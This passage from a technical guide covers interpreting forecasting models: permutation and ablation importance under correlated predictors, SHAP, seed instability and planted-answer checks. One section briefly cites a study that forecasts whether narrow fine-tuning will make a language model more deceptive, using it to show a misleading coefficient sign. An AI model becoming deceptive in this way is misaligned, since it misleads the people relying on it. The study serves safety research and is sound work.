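A linear forecaster correctly handles the unusual days that shuffling creates because it applies the same rule everywhere, but a flexible forecaster may not. For example, a second forecaster could return 50 + z1 + z2 but add 2 GW for every standard deviation by which the gap exceeds 5 °C. Real gaps are that large about once in 640 days, so both forecasters have a mean squared error of 1.00. Shuffling today's temperature gives a score of 2 for the linear forecaster and 4.2 for the flexible one. More than half of the higher score comes from forecasts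 for weather that almost never happens.

Shocks can cause the same problem. At 15 °C, a 10 per cent shock to today's temperature opens an ordinary gap of 1.5 °C, but a shock of one standard deviation opens a gap of 5 °C. Per-standard-deviation effects for highly correlated predictors therefore need more caution than elasticities computed from small shocks.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much extrapolation distorts importance rankings. They generated ten predictors with values between 0 and 1, and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were independent in one version, while in the other the first two had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest stayed independent. They simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 observations for each version. On each dataset they fitted a linear model,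 a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, then ranked the predictors by the effect of shuffling each one.

When the predictors were independent, the linear model, the forests and the networks all ranked them in the same order, with the five predictors that had equal coefficients tied. When two of these five were correlated, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the forests and the networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above the predictor with a coefficient of 1.2.

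In a further test, the researchers lowered both coefficients in the correlated pair to 0.8, so that the pair should have ranked below the three predictors with a coefficient of 1. In small samples, even a modest correlation pushed the pair above them. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 observations.

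To find the cause, they used a simpler case in which the target equals x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling x2 produces points with a high x1 and a low x2, or the reverse, where there are hardly any training data. A tree's predictions for these points are averages from a neighbouring part of the data, which can have a very different x1. Its prediction therefore changes when x2 changes, and the useless predictor appears to matter. A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind agreed closely where there were observations but diverged elsewhere, and the larger swings in their predictions raised the scores.

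The error also appeared in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 predictors with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the trained forest, and low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. The dataset also includes the "feels-like" temperature, which a retrained forest can use instead. The rankings probably differ because of both this redundancy and extrapolation, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

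### Restricting the replacement values

One way to avoid extrapolation is to allow only replacement values that are plausible given the other predictors. Borgonovo and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The first is their method of shuffling residuals on a bell-shaped scale. The second uses knockoffs, which are artificial predictors that imitate the originals and the correlations between them. The third moves a predictor only between the ends of a short interval around its real value.

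A repeat of the ten-predictor test used 2,000 training observations and scored the models on new data. If the replacement values preserve the correlations, calculations from the true rule show that the first two predictors should each score 0.1667 when they are independent and 0.0332 when their correlation is 0.9. The second score is lower than the 0.0438 for a predictor with half their coefficient, because most of the information in each of the two is also in the other.

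Unrestricted shuffling gave scores close to 0.1667 for the linear model and the neural network, and it inflated the random forest's scores. With residual shuffling or knockoffs, the scores for the linear model and the network were close to 0.0332, while the forest's scores varied more. The short-interval method was less successful because one of its two scores was far from the correct values and the other gave the correlated pair the same rank as the independent predictors with the same coefficient.

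The networks did much better here than in Hooker and Mentch's experiment. These networks explained 99 per cent of the variance in new data, compared with 85 per cent for the forests, so they had probably learned the straight-line rule well enough to extend it beyond the data. However, a model can be accurate on real combinations of inputs and still fail on shuffled ones.

The second example from Borgonovo and colleagues shows such a failure. They predicted house values in Boston, in thousands of dollars, from 13 predictors. A regression that included products of pairs of predictors explained 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land reserved for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of house values is only 84. The increase was 0.72 with residual shuffling and still 54 with knockoffs. The top predictors then changed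 from ZN and the property tax rate to highway access and the tax rate.

Extrapolation error accounts for only part of the fall from 220 to 0.72. Restricted shuffling also removes the credit for information that the other predictors contain, which alone reduced the correct score by 80 per cent in the ten-predictor test. The individual forecasts are clearer evidence of extrapolation. To compute SHAP values for a house worth 8.8, the software used the same regression to forecast at artificial combinations of inputs, and one forecast was about −1,000.

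### Choosing a remedy

The remedies for correlation give different results because they measure different things. This is what each one gives in the demand example:

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | How much accuracy depends on temperature as a whole? | 3.9 |
| Conditional permutation | How much does this forecaster use what only today's temperature contains? | 0.20 |
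| Retraining | How much accuracy would we lose without today's temperature? | 0.10 |
| Decorrelated importance | How much would today's temperature matter if it varied independently of yesterday's? | 1 |
| Shapley average | What share of the total belongs to today's temperature? | 1.95 |
| Joint shock | How does the forecast differ when today is 1 SD warmer and yesterday is as warm as usual for such a day? | +1.95 GW |

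**Group ablation** should usually come first, because the data can determine what it measures. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of predictors and then retrain the model. All lags and derived inputs of one series form a natural group. To find overlaps between series, the analyst can predict each predictor from the others with a flexible model and record the R², which also detects curved relationships that a table of correlations would miss. The analyst should fix the groups before seeing any scores. A large group may score higher than a small one simply because it has more members.

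If a group of predictors is tested by shuffling rather than by retraining the model without it, all its members must be shuffled in the same order. Shuffling both temperatures this way keeps the real pairs of daily temperatures and adds 7.8 to the error, twice the 3.9 added by replacing them with their means. Shuffling them separately would again create impossible pairs.

**Conditional permutation** shuffles a predictor only among cases with similar values of the other predictors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, developed it for forests, using the forest to group similar cases. A neural network doesn't provide such groups, but the analyst can define them. In the demand example, swapping today's temperature only between days whose previous-day temperatures fell in the same 1 °C band adds about 0.20 to the error.

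Strobl and colleagues use hospitals to illustrate why conditioning is needed. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, because hospitals that treat serious cases have more of both. Among patients who are equally ill, the association disappears. If a model already includes how ill the patients are, the complication rate therefore adds little or nothing to its predictions.

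They also simulated twelve predictors, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Of these four, x4 had a coefficient of 0 and the others had coefficients of 5, 5 and 2. When several predictors were available for the first split, the trees split on x4 more often than on an independent predictor with a coefficient of −5. Taken alone, x4 does predict the target better, because its covariance with the target is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with −5 for the independent predictor.

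Conditional scores have drawbacks too. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that, in some settings, they were higher for strong uncorrelated predictors than for equally strong correlated ones, and that they varied a lot. Lower scores for correlated predictors are to be expected, because a conditional score leaves out shared information by design, though the paper presents this as a flaw because the pattern does not match the rule behind the data. The variability is the more serious problem. The analyst also has to decide which other predictors to condition on. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, make this choice explicit with a threshold that moves the score towards either the conditional or the ordinary version.

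**Retraining** avoids impossible inputs, and it can take less computation than training a new model from scratch for each predictor. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* starts with the model trained on all predictors, continues training without the predictor being tested, and stops early. In simulations with 5,000 observations, the resulting importance estimates stayed accurate as the correlation rose, for both neural networks and tree-based models. Removing the predictor without retraining overestimated the importance score that retraining gives, and the error grew with the correlation.

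**Decorrelated importance** keeps the rule that links the predictors to the target but assumes the predictors vary independently. Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed it in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) because retrained scores vanish when predictors are correlated, which they regard as a bias. For a linear rule, decorrelated importance is β² times the predictor's variance, which is 1 for today's temperature.

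Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model and squared error, ordinary shuffling gives exactly twice this quantity. Ordinary shuffling therefore has a clear meaning, but a trained model may be wrong at the unusual points that shuffling creates. Verdinelli and Wasserman's most general version has the same weakness, because it needs forecasts at combinations of predictor values with little or no data. Its confidence intervals are also wide.

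They therefore suggest a simpler model in which the predictor has a straight-line effect and the others can have any effect. It takes three steps:

1. Predict the target from the other predictors, and predict the chosen predictor from them too. Keep both sets of residuals.
2. Regress the target's residuals on the predictor's residuals to get β.
3. Multiply β² by the predictor's variance.

In the demand example this gives β = 1 and an importance of 1. The importance is only as precise as β, so with 100 days of data, an estimate of β between 0.4 and 1.6 means an importance between about 0.2 and 2.6. A cruder option is to drop the other predictors whose correlation with the chosen one exceeds a limit, 0.5 in their examples, and then run an ordinary retrained ablation. For today's temperature, this drops yesterday's and gives an importance of 3.8.

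**Shapley averaging** divides the total of 3.9 equally between the two temperatures. It can also give credit to a predictor that the true rule doesn't use. If demand were 50 + 2 × z1 + noise, the two temperatures together would reduce the squared error by 4, and yesterday's temperature would get 1.8 of that, or 45 per cent, only because it is correlated with today's.

**A joint shock** moves the other predictors along with the shocked one. The analyst regresses each of the other predictors on the shocked one, then changes each by its slope times the shock. In the table of four forecasters, this gave responses of 1.90 to 2.05 GW, compared with 0 to 3 GW when only today's temperature moved. The result describes how forecasts differ between warmer and cooler periods. It doesn't isolate the effect of today's temperature, and a joint shock centred on an input that the forecaster ignores would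 also give a large response.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether to credit a predictor that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does. The dispute is mostly about SHAP values, which can handle missing inputs in two ways. Interventional SHAP draws missing values without regard to the known ones, as ordinary shuffling does, while observational SHAP draws values that fit the known ones, as conditional permutation does.

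Take a day when both temperatures are one standard deviation above their means, and two forecasters that both predict 52 GW, 2 GW above the average. The table shows how each version divides the 2 GW:

| Forecaster | Version | Today's temperature | Yesterday's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + z1 + z2 | Interventional | 1 | 1 |
| 50 + z1 + z2 | Observational | 1 | 1 |
| 50 + 2 × z1 | Interventional | 2 | 0 |
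| 50 + 2 × z1 | Observational | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Supporters of the interventional version want explanations that are true to the model. If a forecasting model doesn't use yesterday's temperature, the explanation should attribute none of the forecast to it. An engineer looking for a faulty input also needs to know which inputs can change the forecast. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this version as showing how the model would behave if someone changed its inputs.

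Supporters of the observational version want explanations that are true to the data. This version uses only realistic combinations of inputs, and its results hardly change between two forecasters that differ by an accident of training. In the table, the observational credit for yesterday's temperature is 1 or 0.95, depending on the forecaster, while the interventional credit is 1 or 0.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues from two applied examples that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the application. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests the interventional version for models that use few inputs and the observational one for highly correlated inputs. This rule is weak because correlation is what makes the two versions differ. An engineer checking for faulty inputs needs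 the interventional version even when the inputs are correlated.

The same disagreement exists over ablation scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman later formally required that importance not depend on the correlation between predictors. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) replies that whether this is desirable depends on what importance is meant to capture. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, a letter about random forests, takes a similar view of ordinary shuffling. It calls a high score for a merely correlated predictor "not outright wrong", but warns that people used to regression coefficients may not expect it.

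Grouping correlated predictors removes most of the disagreement between the two versions. In the table, they differ only in how they divide the credit between the two temperatures, so the pair gets 2 GW in every row. The two versions can still give different results for groups that are correlated with each other, such as temperature and hours of daylight.

### Solar forecasters with poor weather forecasts

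Redundant inputs can be useful when one of them becomes unreliable. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied this in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, using simulated solar plants in five US climate zones. Six kinds of model predicted the next 24 hours of output from the previous 72 hours and a weather forecast. The researchers then added errors like those of a real weather model to the weather forecast.

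They applied the errors as a kind of joint shock. Total sunlight consists of a direct and a diffuse part, and changing each separately would produce physically impossible combinations. They therefore changed the total and recalculated both parts with a standard formula, using physical knowledge instead of a regression to relate the predictors.

In a representative case with accurate weather forecasts, forecast sunlight accounted for 44.7 per cent of the total absolute SHAP value, and the clearness index (sunlight as a fraction of its clear-sky value) accounted for 47.7 per cent. The clearness index is calculated from forecast sunlight, so their combined share of 92 per cent is more meaningful than the split between them.

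With large errors, the share of the weather-forecast inputs fell by a median of 39.1 percentage points across 250 daytime samples. The share of past power output rose by 12.8 points, that of fixed physical inputs such as the sun's position by 5.4, and that of auxiliary weather variables by 18.3. With smaller but more persistent errors, the weather-forecast share fell by 10.1 points, and the share of the fixed physical inputs did not change significantly.

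The researchers call this feature substitution and describe it as a tendency rather than a strict pattern. Shares overstate it because they always add up to 100 per cent. If the weather inputs contribute 90 units and the other inputs 10, a fall in the weather contribution to 10 units raises the others' share from 10 to 50 per cent, even though they still contribute 10 units. Absolute SHAP values would show whether the substitutes gained influence.

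An ablation should use the weather forecasts that the operator had at the time, errors included. If an analyst uses recorded weather instead, past output may look almost useless and seem an obvious candidate for removal, even though it is one of the inputs the model would need when the weather forecast is poor.

### A misleading sign, checked by refitting

Correlation can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster that does not involve time series. Further training on a narrow dataset can make a language model misbehave more broadly, and their forecaster estimates the probability that a given dataset will increase a given fault, such as deception.

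The logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, has four predictors. The first is how often the fault appeared after earlier training runs, and the second is how often the model showed it before the new training. The other two are scores from an AI system that reads the dataset. The targeted score rates how coherently the data push the model towards that fault. The broad score is the dataset's highest targeted score across all faults.

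The broad score is the maximum of a set of targeted scores, so the two have a correlation of 0.97. On a standardised scale, the broad score had a coefficient of +2.81 and the targeted score −0.79. Taken literally, the negative coefficient means that data that push a model more coherently towards deception make deception less likely. The coefficient was statistically significant (p = 0.006), so a significance test would not have exposed the problem.

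The researchers refitted the forecaster without each predictor in turn and scored every version on 426 new cases. These cases involved stronger models and datasets that the forecaster had not been fitted on. They used AUROC, the probability that the forecaster ranks a case where the fault increased above one where it did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
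| All four predictors | 0.797 |
| Without the targeted score | 0.802 |
| Without the broad score | 0.809 |
| Without either | 0.736 |
| No negative weights allowed | 0.802 |

Removing either score alone made no appreciable difference to accuracy, while removing both lowered it by 0.061. When the researchers disallowed negative weights, the targeted score's weight went to exactly zero and accuracy stayed about the same. The forecaster's accuracy therefore didn't depend on the negative sign, which the researchers attribute to the overlap between the two scores.

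Removing one score at a time would have misled an analyst into thinking that reading the dataset adds nothing, when it adds about six points of AUROC. The gains of 0.005 and 0.012 after these removals could also be mistaken for evidence that the scores hurt performance, but they are too small to support that, because the standard error of the forecaster's AUROC is about 0.027. Removing the targeted score alone doesn't remove its information, because the broad score comes from the same readings.

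Two refits can check any surprising sign, one without the predictor that has it and one without that predictor's whole correlated group. If accuracy holds in the first refit but drops in the second, the group matters, but the data do not support interpreting the sign separately.

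## Checking that the result is stable and correct

If we train the same network again from another random start, its elasticities can change size or even sign while its forecasts stay about as accurate. Analysts can detect this instability by repeating the training, but they need test cases with a known answer to detect an error that every run shares.

### One hundred trainings of the same network

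Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, measured the instability in networks that predict how people travel. The elasticity formula is the same for these networks as for time-series forecasters. The data came from a Singapore survey in which 2,073 people chose between walking, public transport, ride hailing, a self-driving car and their own car for hypothetical trips. The survey gave 8,418 complete observations with 25 predictors, such as cost, travel time and income.

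The researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings (the number of layers, their width and so on) and kept the most accurate, a network with five hidden layers. They then trained that network 100 times on the same data with the same settings.

Most runs were similarly accurate. Three that the researchers highlighted predicted 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 per cent of choices correctly, but their predictions responded very differently to the cost of driving. In the first, the predicted probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. In the third, the probability started to rise once the cost passed 25 dollars, where there were few observations.

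The table gives five of the elasticities. Its last two columns assume that the elasticities follow a bell curve across runs and that their average has the right sign.

| Elasticity | Mean of 100 runs | SD across runs | Chance of a wrong sign, one run | Chance of a wrong sign, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, to walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 | 22% | 1% |
| Public transport, to its cost | −4.3 | 9.6 | 33% | 8% |
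| Ride hailing, to time in the vehicle | −5.9 | 9.4 | 27% | 2% |
| Driving, to its cost | −1.9 | 5.0 | 35% | 12% |
| Self-driving car, to time in the vehicle | −4.5 | 6.8 | 25% | 2% |

About one run in five would therefore imply that longer walks attract people. This estimate assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve, but a few extreme runs could produce the same SD. Anyone who has the individual runs can count the signs instead.

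The networks' predictions of the share of people who drive varied much less. The predicted share was 46.9 per cent, with an SD of 1.8 points across runs, and the true share was 44.5 per cent. Training rewards correct predictions at the observed points but constrains the slopes between them much less. Wang and colleagues note the same gap in statistical theory, where it is possible to prove that an estimated function converges to the true one but much harder to prove that its slopes do.

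### What averaging repairs

Averaging m independent runs divides the SD by √m, so ten runs reduce the SD of the walking elasticity from 6.9 to 2.2. The averaged response curves were also smoother than the individual ones, and the rise in driving beyond 25 dollars almost disappeared.

Averaging over more runs makes an estimate more precise but does not remove errors common to all the runs. The average of all 100 networks showed people becoming less likely to take public transport as driving costs rose above 20 dollars, although the two should be substitutes. The elasticity of walking to the price of ride hailing is probably wrong too. It averages −2.4 with an SD of 7.6, so the average has a standard error of 0.76 and a 95 per cent interval of −3.8 to −0.9. A negative elasticity means that people walk less when ride hailing becomes more expensive, although some should switch to walking.

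The analyst should also test the forecaster that people will use. If an operator relies on one trained network, that is the network to test, and the other runs show only how much its behaviour depends on chance in training. If the operator averages the forecasts of several networks, the analyst should shock all of them and compute the elasticity of the averaged forecast. The mean of the separate elasticities can differ greatly from this, because it weights every network equally, however small its forecast.

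### Penalising implausible slopes

Another way to reduce the instability is to change the training. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, a later paper with the same main title, point out that irregular patterns can survive averaging. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × penalty on slopes that break the expected pattern

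The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expected pattern is that people choose an option less often when it costs more. The researchers measure success by the share of people for whom the network's response to cost is negative.

On travel surveys from Chicago and London, the penalty raised that share by about 6 percentage points while the networks kept relatively high predictive power. With small samples, it raised the share by about 20 points and improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by around 1.7 per cent. The largest gain, about 65 points, came when poorly performing networks predicted for a population unlike the one in their training data.

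Because this method assumes the sign of the elasticity, the sign can't be reported as a finding. An analyst who penalises positive price responses, for example, can't cite a negative one as evidence that customers dislike high prices. Held-out accuracy still provides a check on the assumption, since a false one will usually make the predictions worse.

A milder penalty discourages rough curves without forcing them to rise or fall. In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) designed a network that estimates how an exposure such as heat affects an outcome over the following days or months. They fitted it to 4,638 days of temperatures and deaths in Chicago. Without a penalty, the fitted response kept changing when training went beyond roughly 3,000 passes through the data, but with one it was stable anywhere between 2,500 and 10,000 passes. A strong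 enough penalty would make any curve stable by flattening it, so a stable curve is not necessarily accurate.

### Separating the sources of spread

The random start is only one reason why a second analyst might get another number.

| Source | How to vary it | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Retrain with the same data and settings | Luck in training |
| Settings | Retrain with other layer sizes, penalties or learning rates of similar accuracy | Dependence on the analyst's design choices |
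| Anchors | Run the test at other dates or places | Real differences in the forecaster's response |
| Period | Retrain on other years, or on resampled blocks of the training data | How much the conclusion depends on this particular history |

Settings can matter far more than seeds. Across the 100 random settings that Wang and colleagues tried, the predicted share of drivers averaged 80.4 per cent with an SD of 23.3 points, against 1.8 points across seeds. But many of those networks were too poor for anyone to interpret, so a fair comparison includes only settings that forecast about as well as the chosen one. Even good methods can give different details. In the Chicago data, Helmersson and colleagues' network and four established methods produced the same broad curve, with more deaths in both cold and heat, but their estimates of the safest temperature ranged over several degrees.

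Variation between anchors is often a result in its own right. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports tests of an AI weather model on three tropical cyclones. The researchers disturbed the starting conditions in the storm's core, in the surrounding area or farther away, and recorded how much the forecast track moved. The region with the most influence differed from storm to storm, so a ranking of regions averaged over the storms might fit none of them.

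A model that gives identical results on every run can still be uncertain, because its estimates depend on the period it was trained on. An ordinary regression on the demand example has no random start, so its results do not vary between seeds. But with 100 days of data, the coefficient for today's temperature still has a standard error of 0.32. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that the standard deviations in their table do not include sampling error.

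Mixing the sources produces intervals that are much too narrow. Suppose elasticities vary with an SD of 0.10 between seeds and 0.30 between anchors, plus 0.20 for particular combinations of the two. With S seeds and A independent anchors, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( 0.10²/S + 0.30²/A + 0.20²/(S × A) )

| Seeds | Anchors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.100 |
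| 10 | 200 | 0.038 |

Using ten times as many anchors barely reduces the standard error, while using ten seeds cuts it by almost two thirds. Treating the 2,000 elasticities in the last row as independent would give a standard error of 0.008, less than a quarter of the correct value. Neighbouring dates also resemble each other, so the effective number of anchors is usually smaller than the actual number.

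### The range across equally good models

Repeated training finds only the models that a particular training program tends to reach. In *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one, and asked how much and how little any of them could rely on a predictor. They call this set of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

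To calculate model class reliance, the analyst chooses a reference model and a tolerance, then forms the set of all models whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. A model's reliance on a predictor is its error after shuffling that predictor, divided by its original error, so a reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

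In the demand example, take all forecasters of the form 50 + a × z1 + b × z2, with the true rule as the reference and a tolerance of 0.1 in mean squared error. These three are all in the set:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After shuffling today's temperature | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 2 × z2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 + z1 + z2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 + 2 × z1 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

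The interval for today's temperature runs from about 1.0 to 8.1, so we can't tell from the data whether a good forecaster needs it. If we shuffle both temperatures together, the interval is 7.0 to 9.3, so every good forecaster in this family relies heavily on temperature as a whole.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 narrows the interval for today's temperature to 1.9–4.4. A sensible tolerance is either the smallest difference in error that the analyst can detect with the held-out data or a difference too small to matter to the user. The analyst should choose it before seeing any intervals.

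For a neural network, nobody can list every model in the set. Instead, one can continue training the network with an extra term that pushes its reliance on one predictor up or down, and stop when the held-out error reaches the tolerance. The true interval is at least as wide as the range between the two end points. Ordinary reruns usually give a narrower range, because training tends to produce certain solutions, such as an even split between the two temperatures.

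A report of the range should list the number of runs, what changed between them, the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of runs with each sign. For a ranking, the best and worst rank of each predictor are more useful than its average rank. A predictor whose rank varies from second to fifteenth across runs has no established position, even if its average rank is fifth.

### Planting a known answer

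Some errors can be found without new data, for example by checking that the effect of a finite shock is consistent with the gradients of the same curve. In the first of Wang and colleagues' three runs, the probability of driving fell by 88.8 percentage points over two dollars, so the curve must fall by at least 44 points per dollar somewhere in that range. They report the steepest slope of that run as about 6.5 per cent per dollar and attribute the gap to the difference between point and arc elasticities (those for tiny and for finite steps). That difference can't explain the gap, because a curve can't be steeper on average than at its steepest point. Either the two figures are in different units or one of them is wrong.

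Detecting most errors requires a stronger test. The analyst adds something with a known effect to the data, retrains the forecaster, and checks whether the usual elasticities and ablations recover that effect.

| What to plant | Correct result | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor unrelated to the target | Elasticity and ablation score close to zero | The network fitted chance patterns, or the test forced it to extrapolate |
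| An exact copy of a real predictor | Shocking or shuffling both copies together gives about the same result as the original did alone | Unstable training, or code that changes only one copy |
| A known effect, added to the target | The test recovers the size and delay of the effect | Wrong units, misaligned dates, or a network that learned too little |

The unrelated predictor planted as a check should look like a real one. Independent random numbers are too easy a test, because real series drift and have seasons, and two drifting series often move together by chance. Simulated series with the same persistence as the real predictors are a better test. If several are planted, their highest score also provides a threshold. With 19 of them, a real predictor that is equally useless and otherwise similar has only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it.

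With copies, only the joint result has a known answer, because the network can divide the effect between them in any way.

For the third test, the analyst could create a new series w with an SD of 1, add 0.5 GW times yesterday's value of w to the recorded demand, and give w to the forecaster as an input. A rise of one SD in yesterday's w should then raise the forecast by 0.5 GW. If the forecast rises by only 0.3 GW, the forecaster or the test understates effects of this kind, and probably understates similar real ones too. This method keeps all the awkward features of the real data, which the analyst would have to invent for a full simulation.

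### What simulations found

Helmersson and colleagues tested their network on simulated data from four known response surfaces, with 200 datasets for each. On the three complicated surfaces, it recovered the total effect of an exposure more accurately than four established methods based on smooth curves or decision trees. On the simplest surface, a tree-based method had the lowest overall error. The network's curves tended to flatten at rare exposure levels, which understates real effects of extreme conditions.

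They also fitted all four exposures together with a fifth that was correlated with them but had no effect. The network's typical error for the fifth exposure was 0.0124 on the scale of log relative risk, or about 1.2 per cent in risk. The best of the other methods had almost the same error, 0.0123. The network's nominal 95 per cent intervals for the fifth exposure contained the true value of zero 95.5 per cent of the time, but its intervals for the four real effects contained the true values too rarely.

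The researchers averaged several networks trained from different starting points. When they added the variation between the networks to the usual statistical uncertainty, these intervals contained the true values more often on all four surfaces.

These results do not extend to forecasters in general. The network adds up a separate curve for each exposure, so it can't learn interactions between exposures, and the joint simulation used only one pattern of correlation. The results also depended on the network's specialised input layer. Replacing it with an ordinary one increased error more than any other change the researchers tried.

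In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting network on the Lorenz system, three equations that meteorologists have studied since 1963 as a simple model of chaotic weather. The system's state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Because the equations are known, they could calculate exactly how the future state responds to a small change in the present one, and compare that with the network's response.

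The network's forecasts had an R² of 0.9999, but its sensitivities varied in accuracy. They were closest to the true ones in the unstable corridor between the lobes, where forecast errors were larger. Within the lobes, the network forecast best but its sensitivities were often poor. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can respond wrongly to its inputs and still forecast well. High forecast accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee correct elasticities, especially in the most predictable parts of this system.

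The researchers also found that each explanation method must be checked against correct values for the quantity it measures. A plain slope, a slope multiplied by the input's value and a slope averaged along a path from a baseline are different quantities. With one variant excluded, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the correct values for the same quantity, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with those for a different one. An analyst who checks elasticities against known slopes could therefore reject a correct method.

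### Scoring explanations by deleting inputs

The true effects are rarely known in real data, so many researchers score an explanation by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and checking how the forecast changes. *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2021) adapts two such scores from classification.

The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) is the average change in the forecast as the top inputs disappear one after another:

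AOPCR = (1/K) × sum over k = 1…K of [ f(all inputs) − f(top k inputs replaced) ]

The ablation percentage threshold (APT) is the share of inputs that the analyst must replace before the forecast changes by a set percentage, here 10 per cent. The analyst draws each replacement at random from that input's own values and averages the score over many draws and all horizons.

A good explanation has a high AOPCR and a low APT. Suppose a forecast of 100 falls by 12, 6 and 2 when three inputs are replaced, whatever the order. If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, replacing them in that order gives total falls of 12, 18 and 20. The AOPCR is the average of these, 16.7, and one replacement is enough to pass the threshold, so the APT is 33 per cent. If the ranking is reversed, the total falls are 2, 8 and 20. The AOPCR is then 10, and all three replacements are needed to pass the threshold, so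 the APT is 100 per cent.

The researchers compared SHAP with a random ranking and two kinds of mean replacement, one using an input's long-run mean and the other using the mean of its window. They tested three types of model on data for electricity use, sales in two retail chains and blood glucose. SHAP did best overall. The long-run mean usually did better than the window mean, and on two datasets the window mean sometimes had a worse APT than the random ranking.

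The two scores can rank explanation methods differently. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020), the earlier version of the study, reports results for a recurrent network that forecast electricity use. For inputs that push the forecast up, SHAP had a better AOPCR than long-run mean replacement (0.114 against 0.086) but a worse APT (14.1 per cent against 13.0). The researchers call their choice of K = 10 arbitrary, and they chose the 10 per cent threshold after trying several.

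AOPCR is also in the units of the forecast, so a model that reacts twice as strongly gets twice the score for the same ranking. For this reason, *Sea-Net* (2026), which presents a network for classifying time series, does not use AOPCR to compare models. It instead uses a planted test, which checks whether the highest-ranked time points fall inside stretches known to determine the class.

A more serious problem is that the scoring is partly circular. An ablation ranks inputs by how much the forecast changes without them, and AOPCR then gives high scores to rankings whose top inputs change the forecast a lot when replaced. *WinTSR* (2024), for example, includes ablation and shuffling among the explanation methods it ranks by such scores. These methods have an advantage because the score is calculated in a similar way to their rankings, especially when both use the same replacement values.

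An ablation test and a score used to check it can also share the same mistake. When the ablation overrates an input because the model is extrapolating, a score based on similar impossible inputs will confirm the ranking. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest disturbing physically coherent groups of variables instead.

Testing with several kinds of replacement helps, because an explanation that scores best under all of them is less likely to do so only because of the replacement chosen. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* says that a good replacement in time-series classification should change the output a lot for relevant inputs and little for irrelevant ones, consistently across samples. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing which inputs are relevant, and the explanation was supposed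 to identify those.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* describes another remedy, which uses several independent classifiers as referees. The researchers disturb the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much accuracy the referees lose. The result no longer depends on the faults of a single model, but an explanation will score badly if it correctly reports that the original model relies on an input the referees don't use. Referees are therefore better suited to finding out what the data contain than to auditing a particular forecaster.

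### Weather models compared with physics

Weather forecasting allows an unusually good check, because a neural model's responses can be compared with those of physics-based models. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on past weather. The experiments started from steady average conditions unlike anything in the training data. In one, they added a constant source of heat in the tropics. The model produced the winds and pressure that theory predicts near the heat, and large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. They concluded from the four experiments that the model had learned realistic physics.

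Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, directly compared the sensitivities of an AI model called SFNO with those of a physics-based model for Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in February 2010. They computed how SFNO's 36-hour forecast of wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on each starting condition. An earlier study had done the same with the physics-based model's adjoint, a program that traces a forecast's sensitivity backwards through the model's equations.

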